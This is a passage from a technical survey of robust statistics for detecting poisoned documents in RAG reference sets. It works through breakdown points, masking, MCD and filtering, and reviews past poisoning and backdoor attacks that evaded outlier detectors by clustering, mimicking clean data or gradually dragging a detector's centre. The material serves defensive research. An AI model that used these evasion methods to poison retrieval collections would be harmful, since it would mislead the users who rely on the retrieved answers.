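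Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, consider a stronger attacker, who inspects all n documents and then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary ones. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) also describes an intermediate case, oblivious contamination, in which the attacker must choose what to corrupt, and how, before seeing the sample.

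The strong contamination model is the safer choice for a reference set taken from Wikipedia, because an attacker can read and edit existing articles as well as add new ones. Huber's model fits a private collection where outsiders can submit documents but cannot read them back.

Keeping the collection secret adds little protection if the defender can gather enough documents. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any method that works against an attacker who has not seen the sample can be adapted to work against one who has. The defender collects a larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it, so an attacker who has read everything still doesn't know which documents the method will use. The bound on the larger sample's size grows with n⁴, which is a trillion for a method that needs 1,000 documents. Some increase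 is unavoidable, since Blanc and Valiant cite a statistical test that needs n samples against an attacker who adds data blindly and on the order of n^(4/3), or about 10,000 for n = 1,000, against one who looks first. Secrecy may therefore still help protect a collection of ordinary size.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest contamination fraction that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's thesis of 1968 and the simpler version for finite samples to David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. For an estimator T and a clean sample x of n values, it is

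ε*(T, x) = (1/n) · min{ k : sup |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞ }

where y runs over all samples that differ from x in at most k values.

For the mean, k = 1 is enough, because changing one value by L changes the mean by L/n, and the attacker can make L as large as they want. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n. If the attacker adds a value to N clean ones instead of replacing one, the breakdown point is 1/(N + 1), as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes. Both are practically zero in a large sample.

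The median withstands much more contamination. Suppose there are 25 values and the attacker changes 12 of them. The median is the 13th value in order. It stays within the range of the 13 clean values, because a value above all of them would be at least 14th and a value below all of them would be at most 12th. An attacker who changes 13 values can put the median anywhere. The breakdown point is thus 13/25, and in general it is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, or about one half.

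No reasonable estimate of location can do better. An estimator is translation-equivariant if adding c to every value adds c to the estimate, as one would expect of a centre. The construction in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* starts from 2k clean values and makes two contaminated samples:

A = (x₁ + c, …, xₖ + c, xₖ₊₁, …, x₂ₖ)

B = (x₁, …, xₖ, xₖ₊₁ − c, …, x₂ₖ − c)

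Suppose T is an estimate of location that shifts by c whenever every value in the sample shifts by c. Sample A adds c to half of the clean values, and sample B instead subtracts c from the other half. Adding c to every value of B gives A, so T(A) = T(B) + c. The two estimates are c apart, so at least one of them is c/2 or more from the clean estimate. Since c has no limit, T breaks down when the attacker controls half of the sample. This happens because the values fall into two groups of equal size and nothing in them shows which group is clean.

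On clean normal data, the median is less precise than the mean. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that a compromise between the two also has a breakdown point of one half. It treats most values much as the mean does but limits the influence of any single value.

Estimators that are not translation-equivariant can have a breakdown point above one half. For example, a rule that always returns zero never breaks down, though it is useless. Davies and Gather point out that knowing the range of possible values in advance can also raise the breakdown point to one. Embeddings of length one have a known range, so their average always stays within the unit ball. If a share ε of them is poisoned, the mean moves from μ to (1 − ε)μ + εν, where ν is the average of the poisoned embeddings. The shift is ε‖ν − μ‖, which is at most 2ε, so ten poisoned documents among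 10,000 can move the centre by at most 0.002. For such embeddings, the size of the error matters more than whether it could be infinite.

Other parts of a detector can be more fragile than the centre. Xian and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the reference scores. With 1,000 reference documents, an attacker who gives 51 of them very high scores can raise the threshold as far as the embeddings allow, so the threshold's breakdown point is about 5%. A threshold at the highest reference score has a breakdown point of 1/n, like the mean.

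The distance to the m-th nearest neighbour is even easier to corrupt. As the example of document B showed, an attacker only needs to plant m documents in the right place, however large the reference set is. With m = 10 and 100,000 reference documents, that is 0.01% of the set. The defender can raise m, but then clean documents on any subject with fewer than m reference documents look suspicious.

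### Masking and swamping

Even a shift far short of breakdown can disable a detector. Masking occurs when outliers distort the estimate of what is normal so much that they no longer stand out. Swamping is the opposite error: the distorted estimate makes clean points look like outliers. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives both as the reason to fit the majority of the data first and then look for deviations.

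Suppose a detector gives suspicion scores to 25 documents in the reference set. Twenty are clean and score 0.85, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.15, with four documents at each value, so the clean mean is 1.0 and the clean standard deviation is 0.1. The other five are poisoned and all score 2.0, which is ten clean standard deviations above the clean mean.

The defender doesn't know which documents are clean, so uses all 25. The mean is then (20 × 1.0 + 5 × 2.0)/25 = 1.2. The variance has two parts, 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 from the spread of the clean scores and 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.0² = 0.16 from the gap between the groups. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.41, which puts the poison only 0.8/0.41 = 1.95 standard deviations from the mean, too close to be flagged at the common cut-offs of 2.5 and 3.

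The usual robust replacement for the standard deviation is the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = 1.4826 × median |xᵢ − median(x)|

The factor 1.4826 makes the median absolute deviation (MAD) agree with the standard deviation on large samples from a normal distribution. In the example, the median of the 25 scores is 1.05 and the median distance from it is 0.10, so the MAD is 1.4826 × 0.10, or about 0.148.

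| Estimates used | Centre | Spread | Poison | Most extreme clean document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation, clean documents only | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean and standard deviation, all documents | 1.20 | 0.41 | 1.95 | 0.85 |
| Median and MAD, all documents | 1.05 | 0.148 | 6.4 | 1.35 |

The last two columns give distances from the centre in units of the spread. With the median and the MAD, either cut-off flags all five poisoned documents and no clean ones.

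Moving the poison further out would not have exposed it to the ordinary rule. If a share ε of the scores lies at a distance D from the rest, the mean moves by εD and the standard deviation is at least D√(ε(1 − ε)). The poison's score therefore cannot exceed

(1 − ε)D / (D√(ε(1 − ε))) = √((1 − ε)/ε)

For ε = 0.2, the limit is 2 for any D. A rule with a cut-off of 3 can never flag a group of equal scores that makes up 10% or more of the sample. With a cut-off of 2.5, that share rises to about 14%. In a very small sample, one bad value is enough for the rule to fail. Rousseeuw and Hubert take five length measurements near 6.3 and misplace the decimal point in one, making it 63.1. Its ordinary score is only 1.79, but its score from the median and MAD is 1,277.5.

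In all three rows of the table, the poison has a higher score than every clean document, so the AUROC is 1 and masking affects only the threshold. In more than one dimension, masking can also change the ranking. The five clean documents in the two-dimensional example are at (0, 0), (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Two poisoned documents at (5, 0) would be 5.00 from the clean centre, and the furthest clean document is 3.16 from it, so a threshold of 4 would separate them.

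If the two poisoned documents are in the reference set, the centre moves to (1.43, 0). The poison is then 3.57 from the centre, while the clean documents at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) are 4.54 away. A threshold of 4 passes the poison (masking) and flags these two clean documents (swamping). No threshold can flag the poison without also flagging them.

Taking the median of each coordinate gives a worse result in this example. The first coordinates in order are −3, −3, 0, 3, 3, 5 and 5, so the centre moves to (3, 0). The poison is then 2.00 from the centre, and the same two clean documents are 6.08 from it. A breakdown point of about one half guarantees only that the centre stays within the range of the clean data. Here that range is wide and has few documents in the middle.

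### The minimum covariance determinant

If only the centre is replaced, contaminated points can still distort the covariance matrix. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, estimates both from the most compact part of the data. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) defines it as a method in which the user picks a number h between n/2 and n, where n is the number of points, and the method selects the subset of h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. If the coordinates vary independently, the determinant is the product of their variances, so a small value means a compact subset. The subset's mean becomes the centre, and its covariance matrix, multiplied by a correction factor, replaces the ordinary one in the Mahalanobis distance.

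Hubert and colleagues show the effect in data on 59 Italian wines, each with 13 chemical measurements. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances flag none of the wines, while distances based on the MCD clearly separate seven from the rest.

A covariance estimate can break down in two ways. Its largest variance can grow without limit, which hides the outliers, or its smallest can shrink to zero, which puts every point that varies in that direction infinitely far away. For data in d dimensions with no special alignment, the breakdown point of the MCD is

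min(n − h + 1, h − d)/n

For n documents in d dimensions, the best choice of h gives a breakdown point of ⌊(n − d + 1)/2⌋/n. At 768 dimensions, this is about 40% with 4,000 documents and about 31% with 2,000. The method needs more than 2d documents to work, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than 5d, or more than 3,840 at 768 dimensions.

An exact search would have to try every subset of size h, and 100 documents have about 10²⁹ subsets of 50. The usual algorithm, FastMCD, starts from d + 1 random points, computes their mean and covariance matrix, and keeps the h points closest to that mean. It then recomputes the mean and covariance matrix from those h points and repeats the selection. The determinant never rises between rounds, so the process converges, though not necessarily to the best subset. FastMCD therefore repeats the process from many random starts.

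At least one of those random starts should contain no poison, which is hard to achieve with embeddings because they have so many dimensions. In two dimensions, a start needs three points, and if 20% of the data are poisoned, all three are clean about half the time. In 768 dimensions, a start needs 769 points, and the probability that all are clean is about 10⁻⁷⁵. Even at 1% contamination, it is only about one in 2,300. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise other methods above roughly 20 dimensions.

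One of these, the minimum regularised covariance determinant, avoids random starts and minimises the determinant of

ρT + (1 − ρ)Cov(X_H)

where X_H is the subset, T a fixed target matrix and ρ a weight. If T is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is the shrinkage that Xian and colleagues applied to an ordinary covariance matrix, combined with a search for the compact subset. It works with fewer documents than dimensions, and Hubert and colleagues report good simulations in 1,000 dimensions.

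The MCD relies on the clean data forming a single elliptical cloud. If 60% of a hospital's leaflets are about cardiology and 40% about dentistry, the most compact half will probably consist of cardiology leaflets, and the detector will flag the dentistry leaflets as outliers. Rousseeuw and Hubert note more generally that outliers can be correct observations from a different population. In a collection that covers many subjects, most clean documents belong to a minority of some kind.

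Tightly clustered poison can also pass for the compact core. In the example with seven documents and h = 5, the subset with the smallest determinant contains both poisoned documents at (5, 0) and leaves out the clean ones at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Its determinant is 2.1, compared with 9 for the five clean documents, because copies of one point add little spread. Seven documents are too few for a fair test of the method, but the same reason would apply in a larger sample. PoisonedRAG's passages for a single question are nearly copies of one another.

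### Why medians lose accuracy in high dimensions

The coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of about one half in any number of dimensions, but the error an attacker can cause grows with the dimension. Suppose the clean embeddings are normally distributed with variance 1 in each of d dimensions. If the attacker controls 10% of the sample and places all of it above the clean median in one coordinate, the median of that coordinate moves by 0.14 standard deviations. The attacker can do this in all coordinates at once, which moves the median vector a Euclidean distance of 0.14√d, or 3.9 for d = 768. In general, the error grows as ε√d, where ε is the fraction of the sample the attacker controls.

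The poison that causes this error need not look unusual. The squared distance of a clean document from the centre is a sum of d terms that average 1, so clean documents lie about √d, or 27.7, from the centre. Poison displaced by 1 in every coordinate lies at the same distance. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that a defender can discard points much further out than √d, but that a stricter cutoff would also discard many clean ones. The ordinary mean moves by 0.1 × 27.7 = 2.8, so in this case its error is smaller than that of the coordinate-wise median. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, can also have an error of order ε√d.

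A better generalisation, known for decades, is the Tukey median, a point that is central to the data in every direction. Its error stays proportional to ε, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, and the approximations get worse as the dimension grows. In 2016, Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues and a second group, Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, published the first efficient methods whose error does not grow with √d.

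### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues that has become standard in practice is filtering. It uses the fact that poison cannot move the mean far without also inflating the variance. Suppose a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction. Those points must then lie δ/ε from the centre in that direction on average, which adds at least

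ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there. With ε = 0.1 and a shift of half a standard deviation, the poison must average 5 standard deviations out and adds 2.5 to a variance that should be 1. In the 768-dimensional example above, the variance along the direction of the poison rises from 1 to about 70.

After rescaling the data so that the clean variance is about 1 in every direction, the algorithm repeats four steps:

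1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the points that remain.
2. Find the direction in which they vary most, which is the covariance matrix's leading eigenvector.
3. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would show, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project the points onto that direction, remove those that lie too far out, and return to step 1.

The removal rule in step 4 compares the number of points beyond a given distance with the number expected in clean data. If the excess is large enough, the algorithm removes the points beyond that distance. For normally distributed clean data, Diakonikolas and Kane prove that fewer than a third of the points removed in each round are clean, so the sample gets cleaner with every round even though some clean points are lost. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) notes that most versions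 may need on the order of d rounds, although Diakonikolas and Kane report that randomised versions usually finish in a few rounds on real data.

The error bound depends on what the defender assumes about the clean data, but not on the dimension in either of the following cases. If the clean data have a known covariance matrix and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the error is at most a constant times ε√(log(1/ε)). This requires a sample of order d/ε², which is 76,800 documents, up to a constant, for 768 dimensions and 10% contamination. If the defender assumes only that no direction has a variance above σ², the error is of order σ√ε and the sample size is of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) shows that filtering also achieves this second guarantee.

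More data cannot reduce the error to zero. Two normal distributions whose means differ by about ε can produce exactly the same mixture after the attacker adds suitable noise to each, so even an infinite sample would not show which one the clean data came from.

The required sample sizes are a serious obstacle for a defender with a few hundred reference documents. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested 500 points in 500 dimensions with 10% contamination. The ordinary mean had an error of 2.47, and the standard filter had an error of 13.49. The filter failed at step 3 because its stopping threshold was too low. In a clean sample of that size, chance alone raises the largest variance to about (1 + √(d/n))² = 4, but the standard threshold was about 1.7, so the filter kept removing clean points until hardly any were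 left. With a threshold that accounts for d/n, the error fell to 1.07, about what the clean points alone would give.

Anderson and Phillips also tried language-model embeddings. They took 400 sentences in which "field" means land and replaced up to 45% of them with sentences in which it means a branch of study. They then embedded the word with four models and tried to recover the mean embedding for the land sense. The filter did badly even with the corrected threshold, probably because it relies on knowing the covariance matrix. A variant that scores each point in many directions at once came close to the clean mean with all four models, provided that it stopped after removing twice the expected share of bad points. This is encouraging, but they embedded one word instead of whole documents, and nobody had written the replacement sentences to resemble the originals.

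A Mahalanobis detector needs a robust covariance matrix as well as a robust mean. Applying robust mean estimation methods to the matrix as one long vector raises the number of dimensions to roughly d². Anderson and Phillips leave that problem to later work.

### Accurate estimates and undetected poison

All these theorems guarantee that the estimated centre is close to the true one, but not that the algorithm finds every planted point. Diakonikolas and Kane base the method on this distinction, since it only has to remove the "consequential outliers", those that can move the mean appreciably. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 documents are poisoned and lie 27.7 from the centre in 768 dimensions. If they all lie in the same direction, they move the mean by 2.8, and the filter finds them. If they lie in random directions, they largely cancel out and move it by about 0.09. Diakonikolas and Kane note that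 it may then be impossible in principle to tell them from clean points.

Poison near the centre changes the estimate even less, though a filter that removes only distant points will not remove it. If poison makes up 5% of a reference set and lies exactly at the centre, the mean does not move and every variance falls by 5%. The defender's distances are then 2.6% too large, which causes a few extra false alarms.

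Poisoned documents that lie among the clean points have little effect on an estimate of the mean, but they may do serious harm in a retrieval system if they reach the generator. A leaflet with the wrong dose can mislead a patient whatever its effect on the average embedding. PoisonedRAG also needs only five passages per question, far too few to move the centre of a large collection. A robust estimate can unmask poison that lies outside the clean pattern, but even a perfect estimate can't detect poison among the clean points.

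### A scanner that uses the median and MAD

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) applies the median and MAD to a retrieval index. Its scanner, released by Cisco, looks for hubs, which are documents that appear in the results of unusually many queries. Some hubs arise naturally in high-dimensional data, but attackers can also make them. In an earlier image-search experiment that the paper cites, a single hub built from 100 queries ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

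The scanner runs 10,000 sample queries, half of them random documents from the collection and half the centres of clusters. It counts how often each document is among the 20 nearest to a query, giving more weight to high ranks and short distances. It then subtracts the median count and divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD). A further check measures how evenly a document's appearances are spread over unrelated topics.

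Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. Nine of the ten had scores in the top ten, and all ten were in the top 20. In a financial text collection, the five planted hubs had the five highest scores. Of a million clean web passages from MS MARCO, 99.9% scored below 5.0 and none scored above 10. Planted hubs in the smaller collections had scored between 13 and 17, but this does not show how a hub would score among the million passages.

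In Cisco's announcement of the tool, Chang, Habler and Narajala say that the median and MAD keep results consistent at different levels of contamination. The results measured by Habler and colleagues are less consistent. The table shows the AUROC of the hub score as the share of planted documents in the collection grows.

| Collection | Up to 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO (images) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
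| FiQA (financial text) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| PubMed (medical abstracts) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| CodeSearchNet (code) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The shifted baseline that Habler and colleagues describe cannot be the whole reason for the decline in AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting one number from every count and dividing by another leaves that order unchanged. The hubs' counts must also have become less distinctive, probably because each query has only 20 places and hubs that make up 30% of a collection push one another out. The median and MAD help with a fixed cut-off such as 10, which would lose its meaning if the hubs inflated the standard deviation, but they cannot make the hubs' counts distinctive again.

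Another reason this scanner has difficulty with poison aimed at a single question is that the poison may rarely appear in search results. In a collection of 5,000 documents, the average document appears in the results of 0.4% of queries, and a PoisonedRAG passage that appears only for its target question may well fall below that average. Habler and colleagues tested a milder case with ten malicious hubs that each dominated one subject, alongside 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of queries. The ten highest scores all belonged to harmless hubs. Restricting the sample queries to the targeted subject brought all ten malicious hubs to the top, but a defender would have to scan every subject an attacker might choose.

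The software that generated the planted hubs had no information about the scanner and made each hub as dominant as it could. An adaptive attacker could accept fewer appearances to get a lower score. Habler and colleagues list adaptive attackers and attacks with low hub rates as limitations and leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

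## Earlier attacks that hid inside the clean distribution

The third premise of the clean-distribution assumption is that poison falls outside the clean pattern. Researchers tested this premise on network intrusions, spam filters and image classifiers years before anyone poisoned a RAG system. The main experiments date from 2010 to 2022 and mostly used small models, so their error rates are outdated. The methods that got poison inside the clean pattern are still relevant, as is a mathematical limit that applies to every detector.

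### A limit on every detector

Let P be the distribution of clean documents and Q the distribution of poisoned ones, in whatever form the detector receives them, such as embeddings. A detector flags every document in some set A. Its false-positive rate is P(A), the probability that a clean document falls in A. Its hit rate, which is one minus the miss rate, is Q(A). The total variation distance is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all possible sets:

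TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)|

TV(P, Q) is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The set the detector flags is one of the sets compared, so the detector's hit rate minus its false-positive rate cannot exceed TV(P, Q).

If P and Q have densities p and q, a short calculation gives the value of the limit:

Q(A) − P(A) = ∫_A (q − p) ≤ ∫_{q>p} (q − p) = ½ ∫ |q − p|

The integral over A is largest when A contains exactly the points where q exceeds p, because any other point adds zero or less. The last step holds because both densities integrate to 1, so the total amount by which q exceeds p equals the total amount by which it falls below p. The limit also covers detectors that flag documents partly at random, because each is an average of detectors that don't.

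Suppose the detector receives a single score for each document. The scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for clean documents and 0.5 for poisoned ones. The poisoned density q exceeds the clean density p for scores above 0.25, where 59.9% of the poisoned documents and 40.1% of the clean ones lie, so the total variation distance is about 0.197. At a 5% false-positive rate, this distance gives an upper bound of 24.7% on the share of poisoned documents any detector can catch. The best detector catches 12.6%, which is below the bound because the bound is tight only at a threshold of 0.25.

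The same distance caps the AUROC. If the hit rate never exceeds the false-positive rate by more than t, the AUROC is at most ½ + t − t²/2. For t = 0.197, this bound is 0.68, and the actual AUROC in the example is 0.64.

The total variation distance limits the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, not their ratio. Suppose a fifth of the poisoned documents contain a phrase that no clean document contains, and the rest look exactly like clean ones. The total variation distance is then only 0.2, but a detector that searches for the phrase catches 20% of the poisoned documents with no false alarms. It could be useful in a large collection, where false alarms usually outnumber correct flags.

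The limit also depends on whether the detector examines texts or embeddings. A detector with access to the texts can run any test that works on their embeddings, plus many that the embeddings alone don't allow. Encoding texts as vectors can therefore shrink the distance between the clean and poisoned distributions but not increase it. Poison that no distance score on embeddings can find may still be detectable from its wording.

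### Judging several documents together

A defender who examines several documents from the same attacker has more evidence. In the example above, the average score of m independent documents still differs by 0.5 between clean and poisoned groups, but its standard deviation falls to 1/√m, so the two distributions overlap less as m grows.

| Documents judged together | Total variation distance | Poisoned groups caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
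|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.74 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |

Poisoned documents can be detected by their similarity to one another even if each one is typical. Suppose an attacker could draw one document at random from the clean distribution and use it as poison, together with four light rewordings. No detector that scores each document separately could do better than chance. But five clean documents chosen at random would hardly ever be so similar, so a detector that compares all five would catch nearly every such group. PoisonedRAG's passages for a single question come close to this case. An attacker who drew all five documents independently from the clean distribution would remove this signal too.

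These calculations assume that the defender knows which documents belong together. A collection of one million documents contains about 8 × 10²⁷ possible groups of five, and some clean groups will be nearly identical, such as successive versions of a news report. A defender who searches every possible group needs a much stricter threshold than one who examines a single retrieved set.

### Poison that passed five kinds of detector

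The most direct test of outlier detection against hidden poison comes from research on spam filters and similar classifiers. The attacker adds labelled examples to the classifier's training data to raise its error rate, and the developer tries to prevent this by removing outliers before training. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed three attacks to evade five such detectors.

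| Detector | Examples it removes | How the poison passed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centre | Those far from the average of their class | Stayed within the permitted distance |
| Slab | Those far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | Stayed within the permitted distance |
| Training loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Formed clusters, which gave the model more reason to fit them |
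| Singular values | Those far outside the main directions in which the data vary | Formed clusters, which pulled those directions towards them |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Formed clusters, so each had close neighbours |

Koh and colleagues let the attacker add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Each detector learned from the clean and poisoned examples together and removed 5% of each class. They ran the detectors separately and scored each attack by the smallest rise in error it caused against any of them. The error rate rose from 3% to 24% for a spam filter trained on the Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% for a classifier of IMDB film reviews.

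Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisoned examples doesn't limit an attack on two common linear classifiers, the support vector machine and logistic regression. If the set of examples that pass the detector is fixed and convex, copies of just two points, one in each class, can produce any classifier that a more scattered attack could produce. The attacker can vary the copies slightly so that a search for duplicates doesn't find them.

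Clusters of poison defeated the last three detectors in the table because those detectors were fitted on data that included the poison. Detectors fitted only on clean documents would not have failed this way. The two detectors based on class averages would have missed the poison even with a clean reference set, because it lay inside the clean distribution. At 3%, the poison hardly moved the averages, and an attack planned entirely from the clean data's averages was nearly as effective.

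None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the detectors, so a defender who tested only those would have concluded the detectors worked. The new attacks also took little compute. One raised the Enron error to 17% in 27 seconds on two processor cores.

Koh and colleagues let the attacker see the clean training data and the test set, which a real attacker might not have. The poisoned emails were also lists of word counts, so they didn't have to form sentences. Even so, the attack barely affected a classifier that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, and it raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish only from 1% to 8%.

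### Bounds on the damage

Results like these depend on which attacks the researchers think of. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had earlier asked how much damage any attack could do once a detector has removed the outliers. Let F be the set of examples that pass the detector, n the number of clean examples and ε the number of poisoned ones divided by n. The loss ℓ measures how badly a classifier with parameters θ fits an example and is never negative. The bound on the average loss is

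min over θ of [ (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; clean example) + ε · max over F of ℓ(θ; example) ]

For any θ, poison that passes the detector can add at most ε times the worst loss in F to the total. Training finds the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so its total loss cannot exceed the bracketed expression for any θ. Its loss on the clean data alone is no larger than its total loss. If the training set is large enough, its loss on new data will be close to its loss on the clean data. The argument also assumes that the detector removes no clean examples that matter much for training.

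Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the detector the true class averages, which no real defender would have. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried raised the error above 4% on either the handwritten digits or the images of dogs and fish, where the certified limits were 7% and 10%. But on the IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the true averages. They attribute the difference to the 89,527 word features, most of which are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. Poison can move a long way along such features before the detector removes it. Document embeddings have far fewer dimensions, but many of those have little to do with any one question, so an attacker may be able to exploit them in the same way.

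The results for the digits were much worse when the detector had to estimate the averages from contaminated data. With 30% poison, an attack raised the error to 40% by shifting an average, which rotated the line along which the slab detector measures distance. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image sets.

### Dragging a detector that keeps learning

A collection changes over time, so a defender may want to add every accepted document to the reference set. An attacker can then move the centre gradually, using documents that each pass when they arrive. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast this can happen. Their detector flags any point further than a radius r from the average of n accepted points. The quickest way to get it to accept a particular target outside that radius is to keep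 adding points at the edge of the permitted region, on the line from the centre to the target.

If the defender keeps all the points, each addition moves the centre less than the one before because the sample grows. After i additions, the centre's displacement in units of r is

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If the defender instead keeps the number of points fixed at n by discarding a random point for each new one, each addition moves the centre by r/n on average, so the expected D after i additions is i/n. The table shows how many additions the attacker needs for n = 1,000.

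| Displacement of the centre | All points kept | Fixed number kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | at least 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | at least 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | at least 19,085 | 3,000 |

Keeping all the old data is safer, but it also makes the centre slow to adapt to real changes in the collection. Kloft and Laskov also tried having each new point replace its nearest neighbour, which preserves more of the old data's variety. In simulations, the attacker still made steady progress, and progressed faster in higher dimensions.

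These figures assume that every new point comes from the attacker. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of them, an average step pushes the centre outward by ν/n radii. When the centre is D radii from its original position, the clean points pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two effects balance at

D = ν / (1 − ν)

The expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack continues. The limit is 0.053 radii for ν = 5% and 0.11 radii for ν = 10%. The formula assumes that the detector accepts all clean points, but the limit hardly changes if the defender stops the updates whenever false alarms exceed a low rate.

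Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on web traffic, using 2,950 ordinary requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would have to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. For one of the more distant attacks, the formula predicted a minimum of 15.2%. In a simulation, that attack succeeded when the attacker controlled 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%.

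An attacker who contributes one in a thousand new documents to a large collection could therefore move the centre by only about 0.001 of the radius. But the guarantee covers only attacks that start outside the permitted region. Kloft and Laskov exclude mimicry, in which the attacker alters the malicious item until it looks harmless. If a poisoned document already lies within the radius, the attacker doesn't need to move the centre for it to pass.

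### Poison aimed at a single image

The attacks by Koh and colleagues raised the error rate for all inputs. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) instead tried to change only the classification of one chosen image, which is closer to planting a false answer to one question. In one example, the attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador. The attacker cannot add that photograph to the training data with the wrong label, but can slightly alter photographs of Labradors, which keep their correct label.

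Training changes a network's parameters in small steps. Each image contributes a gradient, the direction of change that would make the network fit that image better. The attacker alters the Labrador photographs until their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient the otter photograph would produce if it were labeled "Labrador". A network trained on the altered photographs gradually learns to classify the otter as a Labrador. The attack succeeded in 80% of trials on one network when the attacker changed 0.05% of the images in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack reduced overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

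Geiping and colleagues then filtered out the CIFAR-10 images that looked most like outliers. The table gives averages over six runs. The last two columns are calculated from the totals implied by the counts, 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean images.

| Images removed | Poisoned images removed | Expected by chance | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 200 | 12.4% | 8.4% |
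| 20% | 467 | 400 | 23.4% | 17.8% |

The hit rate exceeded the false-positive rate by only 4.0 and 5.6 percentage points. These differences estimate a lower bound on the total variation distance between the poisoned and clean distributions. They don't prove that the distributions are nearly the same, because a better detector might find a much larger difference.

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found a clearer signal in the gradients. When a network was trained from scratch with 500 poisoned images in its training data, the attack needed only 8% of them to work. These images did not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence, so common outlier scores missed them, but early in training their gradients became unlike those of any other image. Yang and colleagues' defence, EPIC, repeatedly groups the images in each class by gradient and drops any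 that end up alone. They report much lower attack success with a slight loss of accuracy. However, the main attacks they tested predate EPIC and so were not designed to avoid isolated gradients.

### Backdoors and latent separability

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained network behaves normally on other images but assigns images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Many defences rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean images form separate clusters in the network's internal representations, which are vectors much like document embeddings. The best-known of these defences, spectral signatures (2018), finds the direction in which a class's vectors vary most and removes the images furthest out along it. SPECTRE (2021) adds robust estimation to this method.

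Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, suggest two reasons for the separation. The network may learn such a strong response to the trigger that it overwhelms the rest of the image, or it may learn a separate rule for images with the trigger that doesn't depend on their content. The researchers designed their attacks to discourage both. Some training images with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the network also has to use the rest of the image. The triggers in the training images are weak and varied, which scatters the poisoned images' representations. The attacker uses the full trigger only after training.

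The table shows the share of poisoned images that each of four defences removed from CIFAR-10. BadNet and Blend are older attacks, and Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend are the versions that Qi and colleagues designed.

| Defence | BadNet | Adaptive-Patch | Blend | Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 10.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% |
| Activation clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
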